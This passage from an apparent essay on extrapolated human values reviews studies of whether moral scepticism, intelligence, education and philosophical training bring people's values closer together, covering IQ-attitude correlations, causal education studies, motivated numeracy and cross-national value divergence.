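| 1 | Fairness | Purity, loyalty, fairness | Only Ana does |
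| 2 | Nothing | Fairness | Only Ben does |
| 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Neither cares |

Ana and Ben agree about all the evidence throughout. They disagree only about how much doubt should make someone give up a value, and no fact about evolution settles that. Someone who fears neglecting a real value will require more doubt than someone who fears being fooled by their genes. If Ana and Ben also judged each value by the ones they still held, the result of their reflection would depend on the order in which they examined their values.

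By the third round they agree again, because neither wants anything. Their values no longer differ, so this meets the definition of convergence. But people hoped that shared values would guide a powerful AI or a group of enhanced humans, and shared indifference can't do that.

Reflection could also be dangerous if it weakened some people's values more than others'. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 scheme, a few people's strong, clear preference might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by many more. If reflection weakened most people's values but left those of a few fanatics intact, the fanatics might have the strongest and clearest wishes. Yudkowsky's rule against acting in the face of strong opposition would not help much if the others no longer cared enough to object.

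### Experiments on moral scepticism

Psychologists have tested whether thinking about the nature of morality changes how people behave. In Young and Durwin's *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012), a canvasser asked 138 people near Boston subway stations to donate to a charity for poor children. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 of them a realist question, whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong wherever a person comes from. He asked another 45 an anti-realist question, whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape morals, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The other 47 heard neither question. People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either other group, and the anti-realist question made no detectable difference.

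Durwin did the canvassing himself and knew the hypothesis, but the researchers report the same basic pattern with canvassers who did not know it. In a second experiment, they analysed the answers of 191 people online, who said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a neutral one. The difference between the last two could easily have been due to chance. After the realist question, 80% said they would give something, compared with 90% in each of the other groups, a difference that could also have been due to chance. The realist question raised the average because more people said they would give the full $20.

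These results are mildly reassuring about erosion, because prompting people with anti-realism did not reduce giving below its ordinary level. But they come from a single leading question, and nearly everyone agreed with whichever version they heard. The question probably brought one idea to mind without changing what people believed. Someone who spent years studying debunking arguments might react differently, and groups of about 45 people are too small to rule out a modest drop in giving.

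In one experiment from a 2013 study by Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak, people who read an argument for moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on one's culture, were more likely to cheat for a reward than people who read an argument against it.

Similar experiments have replicated poorly, which is a reason for caution about both papers. Young and Durwin cite a 2008 study in which people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments. Nineteen laboratories with 4,674 participants could not reproduce that result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Rai and Holyoak cite a parallel finding that people cheat more after reading that free will is an illusion. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues tried to replicate that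 finding in five studies with about 2,500 participants in total, with little success. These results make large effects from such brief prompts less believable, though they do not refute either paper, because the experiments were different.

Even a reliable effect on generosity would not show that moral conviction brings people together. Young and Durwin deliberately chose a cause almost everyone approves of, and warn that the results might differ for a charity that campaigned for or against abortion. If belief in moral truth makes people act more firmly on the values they already hold, each side of that dispute could give more to its own campaigns.

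## Do more intelligent people hold more similar values?

People differ in intelligence all their lives, so if better thinking brought values together, intelligent people should already agree with one another more than other people do. Psychologists have collected a lot of data on intelligence and attitudes, but most of it shows whether intelligent people hold different views on average, not how much they agree with one another.

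### Averages and spread

The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. On most IQ tests the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities go together. It runs from −1, where one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, to 1, where both rise in exact proportion. If IQ and some liberal attitude have a correlation of 0.2, people who score 115 are on average 0.2 standard deviations more liberal on that attitude than people who score 100.

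People with the same IQ still disagree with one another. If r is the correlation between IQ and liberal attitudes, the spread of attitudes among people with the same IQ is √(1 − r²) times the spread in the whole population. With r = 0.2, that is about 98% of the population's spread. If Ana has an IQ of 115, Ben has an IQ of 85, and attitudes follow a bell curve, the chance that Ana is the more liberal of the two is about 61%, compared with 50% if IQ and attitudes were unrelated.

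Making everyone more intelligent might not make them agree more. If an extra standard deviation of ability moves everyone's attitude by 0.2 in the same direction, the gap between any two people stays the same. Values would converge only if attitudes were less spread out among intelligent people. A correlation can't show whether they are, so researchers would have to compare the standard deviation of attitudes at different levels of ability.

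On yes-or-no questions, a shift in the average answer can increase or reduce agreement. If 60% of people say yes, two people chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. If greater ability raises the share saying yes to 90%, they disagree 18% of the time. On a question where greater ability instead lowers the share from 90% to 60%, disagreement rises by the same amount.

### Bright children at thirty

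Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, analysed data on 7,070 people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. At age 10, they took four tests, in which they explained what words meant, named a word that belonged with three others, repeated strings of digits and completed patterns. At 30, they answered a questionnaire, which the researchers used to build scales of trust in politics, opposition to racism, social liberalism and approval of working mothers.

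The researchers estimated what the four tests had in common and what the four attitude scales had in common, then measured the link between the two. An extra standard deviation of childhood ability was associated with a score 0.46 standard deviations higher on the shared liberal attitude in men and 0.45 higher in women, after adjusting for social class and education. These figures are larger than the correlation between any single test and any single scale because the method removes measurement error and anything specific to one test or scale. Even with a correlation of 0.46, the standard deviation of attitudes among people of equal ability would be 89% of that in the whole population.

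The four scales that make up the shared attitude were also only weakly correlated with each other (0.06 to 0.27), so a person's view of prison sentences was a poor predictor of their view of working mothers.

Some of the questions are about facts, such as whether children below school age suffer if their mother works and whether politicians are in politics for their own benefit. Part of the difference between bright and less bright children may therefore come from their factual beliefs and not their final values.

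Calling liberal attitudes "enlightened" in the title also assumes that they are correct, which the data cannot establish. The researchers describe the shared attitude as objective fairness to other people, but someone who favours stiffer sentences could say that fairness to victims requires them. A moral realist might still take the result as a sign that intelligent people are better at finding moral truths, but would need an independent reason to think the liberal answers are correct. Without one, the result shows only which answers intelligent people gave in Britain in 2000.

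### Different attitudes, different directions

The British result fits a broader pattern. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 67 samples with 84,017 people and found an average correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing social attitudes. In 57 of the 67 samples, more able people tended to be less right-wing. Another 23 samples, with 27,011 people, gave an average correlation of −0.19 between ability and prejudice. Adjusting for the possibility that journals prefer striking results weakened the correlations to −0.15 and −0.17.

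Economic views show a weak tendency in the other direction. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, combined 20 samples totalling 46,426 people. People with higher cognitive ability were slightly more likely to favour free markets and oppose redistribution, with an average correlation of 0.07. The results varied so much that Jedinger and Burger would expect a similar new study to find a correlation anywhere from −0.16 to 0.29.

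| Attitude | Correlation with ability | Spread among people of equal ability, as a share of the whole population's |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −0.30 | 95% |
| Dislike of other ethnic groups in general | −0.28 | 96% |
| Prejudice against specific groups | −0.16 | 99% |
| Social and political conservatism | −0.13 | 99% |
| Free-market economic views | 0.07 | 99.8% |

Imperfect tests and questionnaires make the links between intelligence and values look weaker than they are. But even if a correlation were 0.6, twice the largest in the table, the standard deviation of that value among equally intelligent people would still be 80% of what it is in the whole population.

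Among British children born in 1970, the more intelligent ones grew up to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. The correlation between intelligence and economic conservatism was 0.19. Intelligence therefore doesn't simply move people towards one political side.

In a survey of 3,375 Americans, Jedinger and Burger found evidence for two explanations that work against each other. More able people earn more, and higher earners tend to hold more conservative economic views, perhaps because they have more to lose from redistribution. More able people also have less need for certainty, which is associated with less conservative economic views. If income is the cause, ability changes which policies serve a person's interests but may not change their final values. The effect would also be hard to reproduce by making everyone more intelligent, because people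 cannot all earn more than average.

The link between intelligence and prejudice depends on which groups researchers ask about. In 2016, the psychologists Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford used a representative survey of 5,914 Americans that covered a much wider range of groups than most earlier studies. People with lower and higher cognitive ability were about equally prejudiced overall, but against different groups. Those with lower ability were more prejudiced against groups that Americans see as liberal or unconventional, or that people don't choose to join, such as atheists and ethnic minorities. Those with higher ability were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative and conventional, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business.

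Disliking a group for its members' opinions may be more reasonable than disliking one for its members' ancestry. If so, the attitudes of more able people would be better justified, but they would not be more alike, because many intelligent people are themselves conservative or devout and so belong to the groups that other intelligent people dislike.

### Is intelligence the cause?

Children of educated parents may inherit high intelligence and learn liberal views at home, so intelligence and liberal views could be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem because they grow up with the same parents, and genetic data can remove more of it.

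A polygenic score adds up many small genetic differences, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in large samples. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, reports that such scores explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive ability and education. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so once researchers account for both parents' scores, the remaining differences in children's scores are due to chance, like the assignment of patients to a drug in a trial. If children who score higher than their parents' scores predict are also more liberal, their upbringing cannot be the reason.

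*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) used this method with more than 300 American families, some with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about their politics at about 32. Many of the adopted children were born in South Korea and were placed with families more or less at random, so their genes had no connection with their new parents' views.

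Across all the families, both IQ and polygenic scores predicted all six of the attitudes measured, including views on equality and religion. Within families, both predicted social liberalism and lower authoritarianism, and IQ did so even after the researchers adjusted for education and income. Edwards and colleagues also cite a study of about 700 Swedish siblings in which IQ predicted political views about as strongly within families as across them.

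The genetic evidence that intelligence affects some social attitudes is fairly good, but the method has a weakness that the random inheritance of genes doesn't fix. In PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, Edwards warns that some of the genetic differences in the score may not be causes of intelligence. A gene that made people more curious, for example, might lead them to both stay in school longer and question tradition. The American sample also had only 82 pairs of biological siblings, so it could easily have missed weaker effects on other attitudes.

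Intelligence may also have this effect only in certain environments. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports on a study in which the link between childhood ability and progressive attitudes depended heavily on whether people went to college. Deary, Batty and Gale had found that education accounted for only a small part of the link, but they treated education as a step between ability and attitudes, and did not report whether ability mattered more for people who had studied longer.

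### Knowing more and thinking faster

Yudkowsky's proposal is based on what people would want if they both knew more and thought faster, and psychologists measure something like each of these separately. Some tests measure acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, and others measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a pattern. In Onraet and colleagues' analysis, right-wing attitudes had a correlation of −0.23 with knowledge and −0.13 with reasoning.

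PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports a similar difference in personal values. More intelligent people cared more about making their own choices, helping people close to them and the welfare of everyone. These links came entirely from acquired knowledge. People who were worse at abstract reasoning cared more about security and tradition, but reasoning ability was not linked to the other values.

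People who know many words have usually also read a lot and spent time with educated people, and they may have picked up opinions from both along with the vocabulary. If so, a person with a large vocabulary in a society whose educated class admired conquest might admire it too. The tests cannot separate people's learning facts about the world from their learning what those around them approve of, so the results do not establish that information changes values more than processing speed does.

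### Weaker moral foundations

The most direct recent evidence about moral values suggests that more intelligent people hold them less strongly. In *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) studied 1,320 people using a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on a few basic intuitions. The questionnaire covers six: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

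*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies. In the first, 463 people answered a questionnaire about moral values and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 other people did both in one session, and the researchers published their hypotheses in advance. In both studies, people with higher ability gave less weight to each of the six moral foundations. The links were modest and similar in men and women.

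This resembles the erosion of values that debunking arguments might cause, but it could have less dramatic explanations. More intelligent people may think of exceptions to general moral statements and so avoid the strongest answers on the scale, in which case they could still act just as morally as anyone else. People who already have weak moral intuitions may also be drawn to intellectual pursuits, in which case the causation would run the other way.

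The result and the finding that intelligent people care more about benevolence could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Researchers often score personal values relative to everything else a person cares about. Suppose Ben rates care at 5 and tradition at 4, while Ana rates care at 4 and tradition at 2. Ana rates both lower than Ben does, but her relative score for care is higher, because she rates it 1 point above her average and he rates it half a point above his.

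People who hold their values less strongly could also have more similar values. If Ana's loyalty has a strength of 8 and Ben's a strength of 4, and greater intelligence halves both, the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2, but only because both care less about loyalty. If it instead takes 2 away from each, the gap is still 4. The averages that Zakharin and Bates report fit either possibility.

### The exceptionally able

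If intelligence makes values converge, the effect should be clearest among the most intelligent people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, has followed several groups of highly able people since childhood. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 of them who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. They were by then middle-aged, and many had become professors, executives or lawyers.

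The men and women differed, on average, in their ideas of a good life. The men put more weight on full-time work, high income and making an impact. The women put more weight on family, close relationships and their communities, and were more likely to prefer part-time work. This difference remained even though both groups had similarly exceptional ability and had had decades to think about how to live.

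A defender of convergence can fairly say that these are mostly preferences about one's own life, like Smith's preference for beer over wine, and that people can want different careers and agree completely about justice. Some of the differences may also reflect what employers and spouses expected of women in that generation. The averages for men and women also don't show whether the answers varied more or less than those of ordinary people. The study is evidence against the idea that high intelligence leads everyone to the same priorities, but it doesn't show whether intelligence brings people's priorities somewhat closer together.

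### Intelligence and cooperation

Intelligent people might also get along better without having more similar values. In experiments published in 2019, the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested people's reasoning and separated high scorers from low scorers. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

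In the main version, two players who cooperated got 48 units each, and two who betrayed each other got 25 each. If only one betrayed, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose in the high-scoring groups until nearly everyone cooperated, and declined in the low-scoring groups.

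A completely selfish player could have good reason to cooperate here. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose Ben will cooperate until Ana betrays him, and never again after that. If Ana always cooperates, she can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units. If she betrays him in every round, she can expect only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, so she does better by cooperating. In a one-round game, a selfish Ana would betray him, because she would get 50 instead of 48 if he cooperated and 25 instead of 12 if he didn't.

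The high scorers seem to have reasoned roughly this way. When the researchers made another round less likely, so that cooperation was worth less, the high-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the others. If they had cooperated mainly because they cared more about their partners, they should still have cooperated somewhat more.

This kind of cooperation could help people with different values live together peacefully, but it shows agreement only on instrumental values. Greater intelligence helps selfish players see that betrayal is against their interests, but it would also help one of them see if they had become powerful enough not to need the other.

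### Who the studies leave out

Most of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. Of the 67 samples in Onraet and colleagues' analysis of right-wing attitudes, 48 were from the United States or Canada and 11 from Europe. The other eight had an average correlation of −0.14, but they included too few people to rule out a correlation of zero.

Surroundings seem to affect what intelligent people conclude. *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*, from the University of Bath, describes research which found that more intelligent people were considerably more trusting of others in high-income countries, but that the link was much weaker in lower-income countries. One explanation offered is that people in harsh environments have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is beneficial. Two intelligent people, one with honest neighbours and one with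 neighbours who cheat, may each draw the right conclusion and end up with opposite attitudes. Knowing more about each other's neighbours might remove this disagreement, since it is largely about facts.

Social class can also affect attitudes independently of intelligence. In the British cohort, people in manual jobs and people whose parents had worked in manual jobs trusted politicians less, even after Deary, Batty and Gale controlled for childhood ability. Their experience of politics may have given them less reason for trust.

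There is also very little data on people far above the normal range of intelligence. If ability follows a bell curve, a sample of 7,070 people should contain nine or ten with an IQ above 145 and probably nobody above 160. The correlations describe a straight line through the scores of ordinary people. If an attitude has a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence, extending that line to an IQ of 200 would predict a shift of more than one standard deviation in the attitude. But nobody has observed whether attitudes keep changing at the same rate up to that level, or whether people there would hold more or less similar attitudes.

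## Does education bring moral and political views closer together?

Nobody can yet raise people's intelligence enough to see how their values change, but governments have been adding years of schooling for generations. Education also supplies knowledge, the first thing extrapolation is supposed to add. If knowledge brings values together, educated people's values should become more alike.

Most surveys compare graduates with everyone else. Graduates may hold different views because university changed their minds, or because people who already held those views were more likely to attend. As with intelligence, a difference between the two groups' average views does not show whether graduates disagree less with one another.

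### Who goes to university

Much of the difference in political attitudes between graduates and other people exists before the graduates finish their degrees. In *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?*, Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025) used a survey that questioned the same people in England and Wales repeatedly between 2014 and 2024. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most authoritarian), people who earned a degree during those years averaged 5.45 beforehand, and people who never earned one averaged 7.03. The graduates' average then fell by 0.18 and the others' by 0.14, which widened the 1.58-point gap by only 0.04 points. Some future graduates had already started their courses when first surveyed, but using only answers from at least three years before graduation gave similar results.

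Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, compared British graduates with siblings who grew up in the same household, which removes differences in upbringing. She scored attitudes from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more support for equality between men and women, more concern for the environment, and more left-wing economic views. The table gives the difference in scores between graduates and non-graduates.

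| Attitude | No adjustment | Adjusted for background and earlier attitudes | Compared with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality between men and women | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Environment | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Economy | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Chance could easily account for every figure in the last column. But the sibling samples were small, with 1,278 people for the first attitude and 268 for the second. For equality between men and women, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to +0.18, which just includes the estimate from the ordinary method. Simon argues that the small effects on the first two attitudes would have been statistically significant in a larger sample, but this assumes that a larger sample would have produced the same estimates. She also compared people in similar occupations, so her figures leave out any change a degree causes by leading to a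 different job.

### What happens when chance decides

Some rules give one person more education than another who is almost identical, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of education. Firoozi (2025) used two such rules in the United States in *Education and Partisanship*. In Florida, children can start school in a given year only if they turn five by 1 September. A child born a day too late starts a year later but is allowed to drop out at the same age, having completed one less grade. Being born before the cut-off adds 0.15 to 0.20 years of schooling on average.

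Firoozi compared over 5 million registered voters in Florida and California who were born within ten weeks of their state's cut-off date for starting school. Those born just before the cut-off were 0.28 to 0.50 percentage points less likely to be registered Republicans. They had only about a fifth of a year more schooling on average, so a full extra year would reduce Republican registration by about 1.4 to 2.5 points. The cut-off made no difference among foreign-born Californians, most of whom would not have been at school in the state, which suggests that schooling was the cause.

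The second rule gave students in the top 4% of their high school class an advantage in applying to the University of California. Students just above and just below the cutoff had nearly identical grades. For each expected year at a highly selective college, Republican registration fell by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Most of the corresponding rise was among people who registered without choosing a party.

Studies in other countries also find that education makes people more liberal. In *The causal effect of education on political preferences*, Dickson and Kameshwara (2025) use the rapid growth of British universities after a 1992 law to estimate that an extra year of education made people 8.4 percentage points less likely to vote Conservative and 4.9 points less likely to vote to leave the European Union. *The impact of university attendance on partisanship* (2022) uses the pass mark of the school-leaving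 exam required for university entry in Romania, and reports that attending university made Romanians more liberal.

But a vote combines views on many questions, and education may move those views in different directions. Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, tracked individual Britons over time and found that university made them less authoritarian and less racially prejudiced but more right-wing on economics. The graduates Simon and colleagues followed moved slightly left on economics. Scott's graduates had studied decades earlier, so the effect may depend on when people attend university.

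### Changes in moral attitudes

Moral attitudes are a more direct measure of convergence than party preference, because parties can change their policies. In *College and the "Culture War"*, Broćić and Miles (2021) used survey data on 3,370 American teenagers who were first interviewed in 2002 and 2003 and last interviewed at ages 23 to 29. The analysis adjusted for family background, religion, school grades and several early moral attitudes.

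College reduced people's concern for social order, which combines loyalty, authority and purity, but made no detectable difference to how much they cared about harm and fairness. People with a bachelor's degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences scored 0.34 standard deviations lower on this social order measure than people who never went to college, and those who went on to graduate study scored 0.42 lower. For comparison, teenagers who were one standard deviation more religious later scored 0.17 higher.

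These graduates were more likely to agree that morals should adapt to a changing world. But they were 0.19 standard deviations less likely than people without college to agree that there are "no definite rights and wrongs for everybody". Science and engineering graduates showed a similar difference. These results show little sign of the general loss of moral confidence that debunking arguments might cause. People who are more certain that moral truth exists may be harder to persuade when they disagree about what it is.

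The evidence that college caused the decline in concern for social order is weaker than the evidence on relativism. The survey measured concern for social order only in the last round, so Broćić and Miles could not see how each person's score had changed.

### Knowledge or company?

Students may change their minds because they learn new facts or because they make new friends. Firoozi thinks friends matter more. Students at selective colleges said that other students had influenced their politics more than teachers or parents had. Their teachers' politics had either no association or a negative association with the students' later views. The effect of compulsory schooling also fits this explanation, because teenagers who leave school early spend more time with family and older workmates.

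The British results are less clear. Graduates who had moved away from home to study shifted further left on economics than those who stayed, but not on social questions. Students of science, law, business and similar subjects shifted further towards liberal social attitudes than humanities and social science students did. The humanities and social science students were already more liberal before they graduated, averaging 4.9 compared with 6.0 (lower scores are more liberal), so they may have had less room to change.

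Friends can also push people in the opposite direction. Simon and colleagues describe an American study in which affluent students became more right-wing on economics if they attended colleges with many other affluent students. If students mainly adopt the views of those around them, their agreement is better evidence of who attends the college than of the views people would reach through reflection.

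CEV allows for this kind of influence, since its definition includes growing up farther together, but people would be developing alongside the rest of humanity. At the University of California campuses in Firoozi's data, 60% of students were registered Democrats and 8% registered Republicans. Students there might have changed differently if their classmates had been a random sample of humanity, with many more religious people and people from poor countries.

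### Do graduates differ less from one another?

Few of these studies report how much graduates disagree with one another, but Simon and colleagues give enough figures to check. Before earning their degrees, graduates had a standard deviation of 2.1 on the scale of social attitudes, compared with 1.8 for people who never earned one. Afterwards the figures were 2.3 and 1.9. On economics, views became slightly less spread out among humanities and social science graduates (from 1.9 to 1.8) and slightly more spread out among other graduates (from 1.9 to 2.0).

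These changes are small, and the researchers averaged different numbers of answers at each stage, which can itself change the spread. The people who graduated during the survey did so at an average age of 39, much older than most students. Still, if education strongly tended to make people agree, graduates' views should have ended up less spread out than everyone else's, but they were more spread out both before and after graduation.

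The American results suggest that studying different subjects can make people's views diverge. Business and agriculture graduates had almost the same concern for social order as people who never went to college, which put them about a third of a standard deviation above humanities and social science graduates. Family background may matter too. Humanities and social science degrees were associated with a fall of 0.58 standard deviations in concern for social order among children of politically moderate parents, but Broćić and Miles could not detect a fall among children of conservatives. If children of conservatives really changed less, college would widen the gap between them and their classmates. However, the pattern was similar in every group, and the study may have had too few people to detect a smaller change.

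Firoozi found signs that education narrows political differences between groups. Extra schooling reduced Republican registration most among groups that were more Republican to begin with, including men, white voters and Floridians. This would bring those groups closer to the rest of the population, at least in party registration.

### Science knowledge and partisan gaps

In 2012, Kahan, Peters and colleagues reported in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* that education seemed to push people further apart on climate change, although it might be expected to bring them together most easily on questions of fact. The researchers measured Americans' knowledge of science and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. They also sorted people by whether they favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom, or equality and community. People who knew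 more science were not more worried overall. Greater scientific literacy went with more worry among those who favoured equality and less among those who favoured hierarchy, so the two groups differed most among the people who knew most.

In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a large American survey to examine views on six topics. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, the gap between political or religious groups was wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge. They found little sign of this pattern on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Knowledge seems to divide people mainly where parties or churches have already taken sides.

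The link between education and political disagreement varies by issue. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that more education went with a wider gap in beliefs about the facts of climate change. The evidence for a wider gap was weaker on economic redistribution, and on immigration the gap was, if anything, slightly narrower among more educated people.

The gap between parties can also be wider without more disagreement overall. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, less educated members of two equally large parties average 5 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each party. Educated members average 3.5 and 7.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each. The gap between the parties is four times as wide among educated people, but their overall standard deviation is 2.5, compared with about 2.55 among the less educated. In this example, educated people disagree about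 as much as less educated people do, but their party predicts their opinions much better.

### The same numbers with different labels

Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues then tested whether people use their skill with numbers to defend their side. They first circulated the experiment in 2013. After measuring the numeracy of 1,111 Americans, they showed some of them the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

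| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who didn't. The rash improved in 223 of the 298 who used it (75%) and in 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). The right comparison is between proportions because more people used the cream than didn't. At a glance, the cream seems to work because the largest group is the 223 people who used it and improved.

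Other participants saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows were for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were for cities where crime had fallen or risen. For each topic, the researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

When the table was about the skin cream, people with higher numeracy were much more likely to answer correctly, whichever answer it supported. When it was about the handgun ban, their politics mattered too. Highly numerate liberals did well when the table showed that the ban had reduced crime, but much worse when it showed that crime had increased. Highly numerate conservatives showed the reverse pattern. The most numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points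 for the less numerate.

Kahan thinks people reason this way to protect their place in a group. One person's opinion of handgun bans has almost no effect on crime, but disagreeing with friends about it can damage those friendships. People therefore accept a first impression that suits their side but look harder at one that doesn't, and those who are good with numbers can then find the correct calculation.

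Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In 2017, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce the effect, though Kahan and Peters disputed that conclusion. Therese Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedes similar tables about whether accepting refugees affected crime. Participants favoured the answer that suited their outlook by 18 to 20 percentage points, but more numerate participants did so less. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative American sample. There is good evidence that politics can bias how people read a table, but much weaker evidence that being good with numbers makes the bias worse.

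### Different starting beliefs

Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook also proposed a rival explanation for this kind of result. People in different parties usually start with different beliefs about the facts. Suppose Ana has read several studies that found handgun bans reduce crime. If a new table seems to show the opposite, she has good reason to check it carefully, even if she doesn't care what her friends think.

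In 2021, the three researchers reported three studies in which they measured people's factual beliefs beforehand and adjusted for them. Party identity still affected reasoning, but its effect was no stronger in people with greater cognitive skill. More skilled people did tend to rely more on their earlier factual beliefs.

This explanation explains why some people do the calculation and others stop at their first impression, but it does not make a wrong answer about the table correct, since 75% is less than 84% regardless of anyone's views on guns. It also gives more hope of agreement. If skilled reasoners disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, sharing that evidence should help, although even ideal Bayesians can still disagree if they interpret it differently. If skilled reasoners are instead defending a group, making them more skilled could entrench the disagreement.

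Some skills may also be more useful than others. *Contested science* reports that people with better insight into how they were interpreting evidence were less likely to become more extreme after seeing it. Only 11.9% of participants became more extreme about climate change, and only 8.8% about nanotechnology.

The most relevant question for idealised reflection is what people would conclude if they had the knowledge without the pressure to please their side. Yudkowsky's AI might discount a person's loyalty to a party if that person wished to be free of it, as it discounts Fred's hatred. Studies of education cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of social ties, because students gain knowledge, friends and a place in society together. The research is good evidence that ordinary schooling does not reliably produce agreement, but much weaker evidence about what people would think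 if they had only the knowledge.

### Values across the world

Over the last forty years, many countries have become richer and better educated, which provides a larger but cruder test. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes the two dimensions on which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped countries' values. One runs from traditional values, centred on religion, family and nation, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression. Inglehart argued that people who grow richer and more secure care less about obedience and more about choosing how to live. Welzel added that these values lead people to demand more democracy. If every country follows this path, their values should eventually become more similar.

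Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' values had moved further apart. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. For each of 40 questions, they measured the spread between countries as the standard deviation of the countries' average answers. Between the first and last rounds of the survey, this spread tended to grow on 27 questions. It rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is justifiable, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

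Wealthy Western countries account for much of this change. Between the early and latest surveys, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%. Over the same four decades, neighbouring countries' values became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev also found no general trend within countries, with citizens becoming more alike in some and less alike in others.

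Both accounts can be right if countries are moving in the same direction but started at different times. Suppose acceptance of divorce follows the same path everywhere, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but one country is a generation ahead of another.

| Generation | Leading country | Following country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
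| 3 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

Data from only the first three generations would show the two countries diverging, even though they end up in nearly the same place. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Values diverged fastest in the earlier surveys and more slowly later, and in every round, countries with similar wealth tended to have similar values.

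But a simple delay does not explain everything. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but they found no such link in Asia or Africa. They suggest that people in some non-Western countries may respond to growing wealth and power by reaffirming their own traditions.

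Defenders of modernisation can reply that people form many of their values when young, so Hong Kong's values may still be catching up with its wealth. If so, the gap with Canada should begin to close as generations raised in prosperity replace older ones. But if wealth strengthens different traditions, the gap could remain long after both places became rich. Forty years of surveys is too short a period to tell which explanation is right, and even if the gap later closes, the cause could be trade, migration or political pressure rather than reflection.

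## Do people who study ethics for a living agree?

Moral philosophers think about values for a living, often for decades, and know most of the arguments. They are far from ideal reasoners, but they are the best real example of people who have reflected on values for much longer than usual. If reflection makes values converge, we should see some sign of it among them.

### What philosophers believe

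The best evidence comes from the PhilPapers surveys, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) describes the first, which put 30 questions to philosophers in 2009. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 people at 99 leading departments responded, or 47% of those approached. The 2020 survey asked 100 questions of a broader group, and 1,785 philosophers (23%) completed it. The table gives some of the 2020 answers, counting people who only leaned towards a view.

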